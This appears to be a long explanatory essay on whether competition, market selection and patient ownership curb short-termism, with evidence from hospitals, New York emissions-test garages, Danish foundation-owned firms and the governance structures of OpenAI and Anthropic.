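Some health policy experts disputed how to interpret these findings. Bevan and Skellern questioned whether the evidence justified the government's plan to extend competition further. Competition is strongest in cities, so if better heart attack treatments had reached city hospitals first, their effects could have been mistaken for effects of competition. Cooper and colleagues tested for a link with urban density and concluded that it did not explain their results.

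### Did fixed prices make the difference?

Fixed prices should encourage hospitals to compete on quality when the price exceeds the cost of treatment. If the government pays $5,000 for an operation that costs $4,000, a hospital gains $1,000 from each extra patient, and it can attract patients only by offering better care or a shorter wait. If the operation costs $5,500, the hospital loses $500 on each extra patient and has no reason to attract more.

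The 2006 reform offers a test because the government's prices were more generous for some treatments than for others. A study by Moscelli and colleagues, described in *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, found that competition reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements at public hospitals. Hospitals lost more money on these operations than on heart bypass surgery, where competition had no detectable effect. Low payments may also explain why one Californian study linked competition to more heart attack deaths. Cooper and colleagues note that its researchers argued Medicare was paying hospitals there too little for these patients.

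So a fixed price seems to help only when it is high enough, and a negotiated price does not always do harm. According to *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality*, the same Californian researchers found that competition reduced deaths among patients whose private health plans negotiated prices with hospitals. The article adds that most well-conducted studies of hospital competition find better outcomes for patients.

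Better information probably explains less of the English improvement than one might expect. When the reform began, the booking system showed patients each hospital's distance and waiting time, but not its death rate. The website with death rates appeared only in 2007, the last year Gaynor and colleagues studied. Family doctors, who help patients choose a hospital and see how earlier patients fared, may have mattered more. After the reform, planned admissions did grow faster at hospitals with low heart attack death rates than at those with high ones.

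The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that patients rewarded good care, because competition worsened care for hip replacements, where patients could choose their hospital, and improved it for heart attacks, where they could not. Cooper and colleagues suggest that competition led hospitals to improve their management in general, which would help every patient. An abstract quoted in Pack's *How increased ‘competition’ can improve hospitals* supports this, reporting that one extra rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and heart attack survival by 9.7 percent.

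However, based on the link between management and deaths in an earlier version of that research, an improvement of this size would lower the death rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Better management can therefore explain only a small part of the reported gain in survival.

Waiting times may be another reason why the two periods differed. In the 1990s, hospitals could win contracts by shifting staff and money to shorten long waits. By 2006, a separate government campaign had already cut waiting times and NHS spending was rising quickly, so hospitals had less to gain from taking resources away from heart attack care. The government had changed prices, patient choice and information within a few years of each other, so the national figures cannot show how much each contributed.

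### When customers want the wrong thing

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars, which licensed private garages carry out. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Most drivers want their car to pass, whether or not it pollutes. A garage that fails a car also risks losing the owner's repair business. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

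*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It compared cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7 percent of cars failed, this is roughly one extra pass for every 80 failures. The first rival had about three times this effect.

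Bennett and colleagues could not see which passes were fraudulent, so they compared cars on which cheating was easier with cars on which it was harder. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored data, but this also resets several indicators that take time to become ready again. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier could take the test with two indicators not ready, while newer cars could have only one, which made cheating harder. Each extra rival raised the chance of passing by 0.25 points among the older cars but made almost no difference among the newer ones. Honest testing would probably not produce this pattern.

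Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Garages that tested customers' cars did not pass more luxury cars when they had competitors nearby, and luxury car owners were less likely to switch garages.

Bennett and colleagues also argue that new garages led the race to the bottom, though their evidence for this is weaker. Each additional nearby rival increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones. But new garages started out stricter, and the figures imply that they became more lenient than established garages only when they had at least five rivals nearby, while the average garage had fewer than two.

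Fixed prices and a choice of providers thus had opposite effects on car testing and heart attack care. These rules encourage firms to compete on whatever their customers want. That benefits society when patients want to survive, but not when drivers want a pass for cars that pollute the air other people breathe.

### What customers can see and what they want

Competition seems most likely to protect quality when customers can recognize it, when they want what the owners or the public want, and when a firm earns money from each customer it attracts. Gandhi and colleagues' study of nursing homes fits this pattern, since staffing in competitive areas clearly improved only once families could see star ratings.

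The same conditions help reconcile Bennett and colleagues' findings with research that finds the reverse. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a study in which competition reduced corporate misconduct. Firms that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but only where they faced strong competition. Firms under competitive pressure also spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Customers can punish a firm like this only if they find out about the misconduct and object to it. The drivers in New York knew that some garages were lenient and chose them for that reason.

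Competition does less to curb short-termism when quality takes years to show. Suppose one repair chain trains its technicians well and a rival does not. For the first few years their repairs look alike, and the rival charges less. Customers may eventually notice that the rival's repairs fail sooner, but by then the careful chain may have cut its own training or gone out of business.

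## Do markets weed out short-sighted firms?

A market removes the wrong firm if a careful repair chain closes before its cheaper rival's neglect becomes apparent. Many economists have instead expected markets to weed out short-sighted firms through selection, in which more profitable firms grow and less profitable ones exit. Selection could make an industry more far-sighted even if no manager changed his behaviour, so it is separate from the pressure that competition puts on managers inside surviving firms.

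### Surviving firms and maximum profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could predict how an industry would change even though managers cannot foresee the results of their decisions. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations, soon the only travellers still moving will be on that road. Similarly, if wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour are more likely to survive. The industry will then use less labour per machine, even if every manager leaves his workforce unchanged.

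Alchian argued that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one. It has to do better than its actual rivals, which may all be badly run, and it may also survive through luck. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company may therefore have lasted a century by chance, and nobody can tell without knowing how many similar companies started out.

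In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that a business will prosper and expand if it behaves as though it were maximizing its returns, and will otherwise lose resources (quoted in Dutta and Radner, 1999, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*). On this view, economists can assume that firms maximize profit, whatever their managers think they are doing. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes Alchian's claim as much milder, because he expected selection to favour only the relatively better firms.

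If Friedman was right about long-run profit, a firm that skips worthwhile training should eventually shrink or fail. By Alchian's reasoning, it can survive indefinitely as long as its rivals skip training too.

### What selection needs in order to work

Sidney Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) was an early critique of the stronger claim. Selection can spread a habit only if firms keep it. If a chain trains its staff well one year and badly the next, its growth after the good year does nothing to spread good training. Selection also requires profitable firms to expand, but the owner of an excellent repair shop may be content with one. New firms keep arriving, and they may be no better than the ones that failed. Selection takes time, and conditions may change before it has finished.

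Imitation can speed up the process, because a firm can copy a successful rival instead of being replaced by it. Alchian thought imitation plays the role in business that heredity plays in biology. But firms copy what they can see, so if a chain grows quickly after cutting its prices and its training, others may follow years before the repairs begin to fail. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (Organizations and Markets, 2007) raises the opposite danger, that imitation could wipe out an efficient pioneer's advantage before the pioneer has profited from it. For instance, a rival might hire away the technicians that a careful chain has trained.

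Managers can also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the best policy. He compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to go down. Training similarly lowers profit before raising it, so a manager who keeps only the changes that improve this year's result will never discover the later gain.

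Winter and Richard Nelson, quoted in Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), further object that the most profitable way to run a firm may depend on market conditions, which change as some firms grow and others shrink. For example, a chain that skips training might earn the most while every shop is fully booked, but the least once customers can be choosy.

### Two repair chains

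Suppose two repair chains are each worth $100 million and divide a market in proportion to their value. Both reinvest everything they earn, and neither can raise outside money. The short-sighted chain skips training its technicians and grows by 12 percent a year, while the patient chain trains them and grows by 8 percent.

| End of year | Short-sighted chain | Patient chain | Patient chain's market share |
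|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 50.0% |
| 5 | $176 million | $147 million | 45.5% |
| 6 | $197 million | $159 million | 44.6% |
| 10 | $311 million | $216 million | 41.0% |
| 20 | $965 million | $466 million | 32.6% |

After year 10, customers discover that the short-sighted chain's repairs fail early, and it loses a fraction L of its value. It ends up smaller than the patient chain only if:

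1.12^10 × (1 − L) < 1.08^10

L must therefore be more than about 30 percent. If the cost appears only after year 20, L must be more than about 52 percent, because the short-sighted chain has had longer to build its lead.

So far the patient chain has been able to wait. Now suppose that a chain needs 45 percent of the market to survive, perhaps because it has to spread the cost of a parts warehouse over enough repairs. The patient chain falls below 45 percent in year 6 and closes, four years before the hidden cost appears. If it had lasted until year 10, a loss of more than 43 percent would have closed the short-sighted chain instead. With the patient chain gone, customers have nowhere better to go, and the short-sighted chain may survive even a loss that large.

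Market selection works better when neglect brings only a small advantage. If skipping training raised growth from 8 to 9 percent, shrinking by 9 percent after year 10 would leave the short-sighted chain smaller than the patient one. Even without that setback, the patient chain would keep at least 45 percent of the market until year 22.

### Outside money, new firms and other people's losses

Outside investors could save the patient chain if they knew about the hidden cost. Suppose the short-sighted chain will lose half its value after year 10, and investors require a return of 8 percent. If they based their price on what each chain will be worth after year 10, they would pay $72 million for the short-sighted chain at the start and $100 million for the patient one.

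If investors did not know about the cost, they would pay $144 million for the short-sighted chain and probably offer it more money to expand. If that raised its growth to 15 percent a year, the patient chain would fall below 45 percent of the market in year 4 instead of year 6. Investors have to know which chains neglect training, because knowing that some do, as they do in Stein's model, isn't enough.

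New firms can undo some of the damage. Once the short-sighted chain's repairs start to fail, a careful newcomer has a chance to compete if it can start small, which it can't do in a market where a chain needs a 45 percent share. Newcomers may also be short-sighted. If one short-sighted chain and one patient chain open every year, and the short-sighted ones last 10 years while the patient ones last 20, the market will settle at ten short-sighted chains and twenty patient ones. A third of the chains will then be short-sighted at any time, even though each of those fails early.

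Harm that a firm does not bear also has no effect on whether the market weeds it out. Suppose the neglect does harm equal to 60 percent of the short-sighted chain's value, but two-thirds of the harm falls on customers who never trace the faults to the chain. The chain loses 20 percent of its value and is still worth $248 million after year 10, compared with $216 million for the patient chain. The lenient New York garages are a more extreme case, because their customers wanted the leniency and it would not have become unprofitable with time.

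### Why the most profitable firms may not last

In Dutta and Radner's model, firms that maximize profit, defined as the present value of all their dividends, are certain to fail eventually. An entrepreneur raises money, earns an uncertain income and pays dividends, and the firm goes bankrupt if its reserves run out. A dollar kept in reserve protects the firm against losses but delays a dividend, and each further dollar adds less protection. The owner who maximizes profit therefore lets reserves build up to a ceiling and pays out everything above it. However high the ceiling, a long enough run of losses will one day exhaust the reserves.

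Suppose a firm earns an average of $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million. The simplest version of the model then gives these results for three owners:

| Owner's policy | Reserves at the start | How long the firm lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit at a discount rate of 8% | $6.5 million (the ceiling) | 44 years on average |
| Maximizes profit at a discount rate of 20% | $3.6 million (the ceiling) | 6.5 years on average |
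| Pays out $800,000 a year and keeps the rest | $6.5 million | 48% chance of never failing |

To investors who require 8 percent, the firm in the last row is worth about $8.1 million, compared with $12.5 million for the one in the first row. That is still more than the $6.5 million it starts with, so it may be able to attract investors. Dutta and Radner showed that only the least productive firms that investors are willing to finance have to maximize profit. A firm with a better business can promise investors the return they require and still keep some cash. If every generation of new firms includes some cautious ones, these accumulate while the profit maximizers fail, and after a very long time hardly any of the surviving firms maximize profit.

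This undermines Friedman's argument, but it doesn't mean that selection favours short-sighted firms. The surviving firms keep more cash than their shareholders would like, which is what Jensen accused managers of doing. An owner who discounts the future at 20 percent, like the head of the family repair business, keeps small reserves and fails much sooner than one who discounts it at 8 percent. However, the model leaves out hidden neglect, because nothing the owner does to raise earnings today reduces them later.

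Dutta and Radner considered several ways Friedman's conclusion might still hold. Investors could take over a firm that hoards cash, but takeovers are expensive, so the threat might only limit the hoarding. Other firms could copy the best technology, but if copying takes any time at all, some firms will meanwhile earn enough to attract investors without maximizing profit. Friedman's argument holds in the model only if anyone can copy the best firm instantly and without limit.

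A firm can also outlast its rivals by hurting them, as Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989). Schaffer called such behaviour spiteful. It requires market power, which here means being large enough to affect a rival's profit, so it would not work among thousands of small repair shops. Suppose two chains each earn $10 million a year and need $6 million to pay their lenders. One cuts its prices so far that its own profit falls to $7 million and its rival's to $5 million. It is now less likely to survive than before, but more likely to survive than its rival, which was maximizing profit.

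### Patience and accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley found more support for Friedman, at least when firms grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. In their model, the firms that last have the highest β × R over time, where R is the revenue from each extra dollar invested and β is the owner's patience, measured as the weight he gives next year relative to this year. In their examples, the owner reinvests a fraction β of the firm's revenue.

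If two owners are equally patient, the one whose firm earns the higher return drives out the other. But patience can make up for a lower return. Suppose an impatient owner reinvests 90 percent of revenue and gets back $1.15 for each dollar invested, so his firm grows by 3.5 percent a year. A patient owner reinvests 95 percent and gets back $1.10, so hers grows by 4.5 percent. Her firm will eventually dominate although it is less profitable. Selection is slow, however. If the firms start out the same size, hers will be only 1.6 times as large after 50 years.

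This advantage comes from how much owners reinvest, not how well they look after their business. Both repair chains in the earlier example reinvested everything, so the careful chain's patience didn't give it this advantage.

Selection for profit can also leave an industry with inefficient firms. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two efficient firms and two inefficient ones make two goods that people want in nearly fixed proportions. When a firm makes too much of one good, the good's price collapses and the firm loses money, so profits swing. If the swings are large enough, both efficient firms disappear. A newcomer with one of the efficient technologies would then fail even if it started with a third of all the firms' capital. This is the kind of problem Nelson and Winter had in mind, because which firm is more profitable depends on how much the others produce.

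If all investors forecast correctly, they could prevent these swings. They would never finance an unprofitable firm, so the market would have nothing to weed out. When investors disagree, a badly run firm can raise money from those who overrate it, as long as they have money to invest.

Mistaken investors reliably lose out to accurate ones if both are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible future event. Anyone with a wrong belief then tends to lose money to somebody with a better one. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, the wealth of mistaken investors may grow instead, for example because too much optimism might lead them to save more than realistic investors do.

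Markets are far from complete for the costs that short-sighted firms hide. Nobody sells a contract that pays out if a particular repair chain's customers leave in ten years. An investor who suspected neglect could borrow shares in the chain and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. But if he sold $1 million of shares at the start, he would owe $3.1 million by year 10, just before his suspicion was confirmed.

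### Which factories close?

Evidence on real businesses shows that selection does favour efficiency, but not efficiency alone. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries in which they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. This let them distinguish physical productivity, the output from a given set of inputs, from revenue productivity, the sales from the same inputs:

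revenue productivity = physical productivity × price

Suppose two concrete plants use the same labour, energy, materials and equipment. One makes 1,000 tonnes and sells them at $90 a tonne, earning $90,000. The other makes 900 tonnes and sells them at $110 a tonne, earning $99,000. The first plant is more productive, but the second earns more, so it may be more likely to survive.

Foster and colleagues found that producers with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices. Earlier studies had measured productivity by revenue. Because lower prices reduce revenue, this hid part of the efficient producers' advantage and understated how much efficiency helps survival. Plants were more likely to close if they had lower physical productivity, lower prices or weaker demand. Survival therefore depends on profitability, which reflects demand as well as efficiency.

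The result seems reliable, although the census of American factories on which such research depends has many gaps. In 2002, 79 percent of its records contained an estimate for at least one quantity needed to calculate productivity. The Census Bureau's estimates also made factories look more alike than they were. *Imputation in U.S. Manufacturing Data and Its Implications for Productivity Dispersion* (White, Reiter and Petrin, 2016) used a method that preserved more of the differences, and Foster and colleagues' findings on exit held up well.

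Selection on profitability protects unmeasured quality only where customers notice and reward it. Where they can't do this, a plant that skimps on quality is more likely to survive. It may even appear more productive, because physical productivity is measured in tonnes of concrete, regardless of whether the concrete cracks fifteen years later. Foster and colleagues' comparison makes most sense for nearly uniform products, so it provides little evidence about industries such as nursing care, where quality varies widely and is hard to see.

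### The missing evidence on survival

There is little evidence on whether short-sighted firms outlast patient ones. The studies that best identify short-termism, such as those on vesting shares and reporting frequency, follow firms for five years at most. Census data on factories show which ones closed, but not whether their managers were giving up long-run value.

A convincing study would identify short-sighted and patient firms at the start, then follow all of them long enough for the delayed harm from short-sighted decisions to appear. Leaving out patient firms that closed early would make patience look safer than it is. The study would also need to measure harm to customers and others, because a firm that shifts the harm onto them could survive for decades.

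Researchers would also have to distinguish failures from takeovers, since a firm can be bought because it is doing well. A study that only counted exits would record Bazaarvoice's purchase of PowerReviews the same way as a bankruptcy.

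## Do patient owners protect firms from short-term pressure?

A repair chain that trains its staff can outlast a careless rival only if its owners will wait for the results. Families and foundations can often wait longer than stock-market investors because they don't intend to sell. Buyout funds also own private companies but plan to sell them within a few years, so keeping a company off the stock market is not enough to give it patient owners.

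### Listed and private companies

In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested substantially more, and their investment responded more strongly to growth in sales. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. Stein's model predicts this, because managers gain more from inflating earnings when investors give the latest figure more weight.

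Companies of the same size in the same industry can still have different prospects, so the researchers also looked at changes in state taxes on corporate profit, which alter the return on investment for listed and private companies alike. Private companies adjusted their investment, but listed ones barely did. The researchers also followed companies that had listed only so that existing owners could sell shares, not to pay for expansion. These companies became less responsive to new opportunities after they listed.

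Gilje and Taillard (2016) found the reverse among American natural gas producers in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* Across 74,670 drilling projects, private companies responded less than listed ones when investment opportunities changed. Differences in the companies' prospects are less likely to explain this result, because a gas well is much the same investment whoever drills it and no single producer controls the price of gas. Private companies adjusted the number of cheap wells they drilled, but when expensive new wells became attractive, they sold the projects to listed companies, apparently because they could not raise enough money to drill the wells themselves.

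Both results may be right. Drilling requires a lot of money, which listed companies can raise more easily. Investors can also count wells, and the cost of a successful well is spread over several years in the accounts, so managers have little reason to cut drilling to raise this year's profit. A private owner should have more of an advantage in staff training, which costs less but is deducted in full from the current year's profit, though neither study measured training.

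*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that listed on the American stock market with companies that applied to list but withdrew and stayed private. Companies that withdraw may have worse prospects, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq share index during the two months after each company applied. If the market falls just after a company applies, that company is more likely to withdraw than a similar one that applied six months earlier, for a reason unrelated to its research. The comparison works as long as such a brief fall does not otherwise affect the patents a company produces years later.

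Going public did not clearly change how many patents companies produced, but those patents were cited about 40 percent less often. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers who feared dismissal less took more risks with research.

The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from other firms, so the fall in citations doesn't show that they innovated less overall. Some inventors may have left because the listing made them rich, which could happen even if every manager and investor was patient.

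### How a foundation-owned firm works

A foundation-owned firm is a business controlled by a foundation that has no owners of its own. In Denmark, foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. A founder typically gives the foundation enough shares to control the company and cannot take them back. The foundation's charter sets out its purpose, which is often to look after the company and to support a cause such as scientific research.

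A foundation's board usually chooses its own new members, but some charters give that choice to outsiders. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, for example, elects the board of the Carlsberg Foundation. A government agency supervises the foundations and can intervene if a board ignores its charter.

A rival cannot buy the foundation, because the foundation has no shares. The company can still have outside shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares, but its shares carry extra votes, so it has about 77 percent of the votes. Someone who bought every other share would still be outvoted. The foundation receives dividends like any other shareholder, and can keep the money in reserve, invest it or give it away as grants.

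*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies that had other kinds of owner. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite a 40-year survival rate of about 60 percent, compared with about 10 percent for other companies. Earlier studies had found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as investor-owned ones, which was surprising because managers who answer to no personal owner might be expected to waste money.

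Low debt would help any company survive, as large reserves do in Dutta and Radner's model. Managers' long tenure is harder to interpret, because it may mean that they have time to finish slow projects or that they keep their jobs after doing them badly.

Founders also choose foundation ownership for companies they expect to last. Suppose one company in ten is so strong that it has a 60 percent chance of surviving for 40 years, and the others have a 5 percent chance. If only a few founders create foundations, and all of them own strong companies, 60 percent of foundation-owned companies will survive, compared with about 10 percent of the rest. This matches the gap that advocates quote, even though foundation ownership has no effect on survival in this example. Researchers can compare companies of the same size and industry, but they cannot observe what the founders expected.

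Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, studied more than 100 Danish foundation-owned companies and found that they were more profitable when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. A board that doesn't help run the company may find it easier to judge its managers. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that patient owners still need to supervise managers.

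### When a foundation loses patience

Novo Nordisk grew quickly by selling drugs for diabetes and weight loss, but then lost ground in the United States to Eli Lilly and to cheaper copies of its drugs. In May 2025, after its share price had fallen by more than half in a year, the company announced that its chief executive would leave.

The foundation then wanted to change the board as well. The directors proposed adding some new members while keeping enough of the old ones for continuity, but the foundation wanted a larger change at once. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors said they would step down because they could not agree with the foundation. The next month shareholders elected a new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive. He said the board had been too slow to recognize changes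 in the American market.

The foundation held about 77 percent of the votes, so it could decide the outcome without other shareholders' support. Its control protected Novo Nordisk's managers from takeovers and hostile investors, but not from the foundation.

The foundation may still have been acting for the long term, since an owner who plans to hold a company for a century has good reason to replace a board that it thinks is failing. It is too early to know whether the foundation was right about Novo Nordisk. The dispute left the same person in charge of both the foundation's board and the company's, which may make it harder for the foundation to judge the company independently.

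### Shares with extra votes and staggered boards

Companies can protect their managers without being owned by a foundation. With dual-class shares, founders keep shares that carry more votes than those they sell to the public. With a staggered board, shareholders elect only about a third of the directors each year, so a hostile bidder has to win two annual elections to gain a majority.

Dual-class shares featured in 41 percent of American stock-market listings in 2025, up from about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Dual-class technology companies that had listed since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class of share lagged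 by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept few votes, so the shares may have done well because the companies were better to begin with. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder no longer runs the company well.

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found signs that this protection can shelter poor managers. The more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the equity, the more the chief executive earned and the more often the company made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. An insider with half the votes but 5% of the equity bears only 5 cents of each dollar the company wastes.

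Evidence on staggered boards is mixed. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) linked them to lower company value. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) followed companies over time and found no drop in value when a company adopted one. Value tended to rise at companies that did a lot of research. Protection from shareholders may therefore be worth more where investors find it hard to judge what managers are doing.

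### OpenAI's foundation

Two leading AI developers have created bodies that resemble the Danish foundations in some ways. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' profits. Its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

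The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The OpenAI Foundation can remove directors, but so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the change. Shareholders other than the Foundation can dismiss at most a third of the board in any twelve months. Delaware's attorney general described the Foundation as having "sole power" to remove directors, as reported in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

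If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a dismissal, holders of 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it. If sales of new shares reduced the Foundation's stake to 15 percent, 78 percent would be enough. Shareholders could then remove the whole board in about two years, but the Foundation would still choose all the replacements, so a hostile buyer could not install its own directors.

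The Foundation also has a safety and security committee, which can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety standards. An agreement with California's attorney general (California AG, 2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this rule the most important of the 20 concessions that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general can take legal action if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any deal that would narrow the Foundation's rights.

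The main weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. At first the only exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Delaware required a second such director within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

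Directors who sit on both boards would have to dismiss themselves or their colleagues to correct a mistake by the company. Hansmann and Thomsen's result also suggests that separate boards supervise better, although it is based on profit rather than loyalty to a public purpose.

The Foundation may also have financial reasons to favour growth. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That would require the price to grow by about 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation towards speed when caution would be better for the public. The warrant rewards growth over a longer period than most executives' pay does, but an owner who is patient about profit can still take too many risks with other people's safety.

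### Anthropic's trust

The AI company Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep it to its purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

According to the *Form S-1* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust holds a special class of share, Class T. This share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, in practice four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the Class T nor the Class F share gives any right to profits.

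Public investors buy Class A shares, which together carry at most 49.9 percent of the general vote. Business partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few matters.

Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds it. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public. Once the share lapses, the board will become staggered, with directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would make it harder for a new group of investors to change the board quickly after the founders have left.

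| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects four of seven; the founders have 50.1% of the vote on the others |
| Who can remove them | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within yearly limits | The trust can remove the four it elects |
| Protecting body's financial stake | 26% of shares at closing, plus a warrant | None |
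| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission, shareholders and others affected |
| Stock-market listing | Not yet | Since 19 November 2026 |

On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety than Anthropic's trustees. The trustees face less financial temptation, but they also lose nothing personally if Anthropic is badly run. A Danish foundation usually depends on its company's dividends to fund its grants, so it has a reason to watch costs.

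The founders' arrangement resembles those that Masulis and colleagues studied. By Lichtenberg's figures, they own roughly a tenth of the company between them, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. They could end up with half the general vote and about 2 percent of the shares. That would make it easier for them to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, which is the purpose of the structure, but also to waste other people's money.

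The trust's independence is less clear. Existing trustees elect new ones, as on many Danish boards, but Anthropic's founders were involved in choosing the first trustees. One of the five trustee positions was empty in late October. Earlier that month, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of the trust's four seats on the company's board was also empty. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties, so at that point the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to elect.

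The agreement that governs the trust was not public at the time, and loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. The company then changed its charter for the listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's power depends partly on people who own shares in the company.

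### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offering price of $83 a share. It raised about $91.6 billion from the public sale, and seven business partners bought another $26 billion of shares without normal voting rights (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). In early November its president still expected it to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

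The listing gives Anthropic quarterly results, analysts' forecasts and a share price that moves every day, though it does not let investors take over the company or vote out its founders. As in Stein's model, managers who are safe from a takeover will still care about the share price if the company has to sell new shares.

Anthropic may well need more money. By Mowshowitz's count, it had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing and had $131 billion in hand before the listing. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so sales can cover some of this spending, but probably not all. A disappointing quarter could make the rest more expensive to raise. Revenue grew by 45 percent in those three months, which Mowshowitz thought slow for Anthropic. The company's value implied by prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on the news. The drop was small, but it shows that investors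 were already watching single quarters before the shares began to trade.

Investors also cannot easily see how much care a developer puts into testing its models, and Stein expected managers to cut this kind of spending. The trust could replace directors who allowed such cuts if it found out about them. Its powers over the board do not obviously let it block an individual decision. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final say over whether to release a dangerous model.

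OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the decision last. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors pressured the board, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode does not show what would happen if a board stopped an unsafe release.

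The new structures give Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Foundation clear rights, but neither body can force employees to stay or investors to provide more money. Nobody yet knows whether the trustees would remove a director whom Anthropic's founders wanted to keep, or whether the Foundation would delay a profitable model while OpenAI's rivals released theirs.

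## Do firms aim AI at short-term measures?

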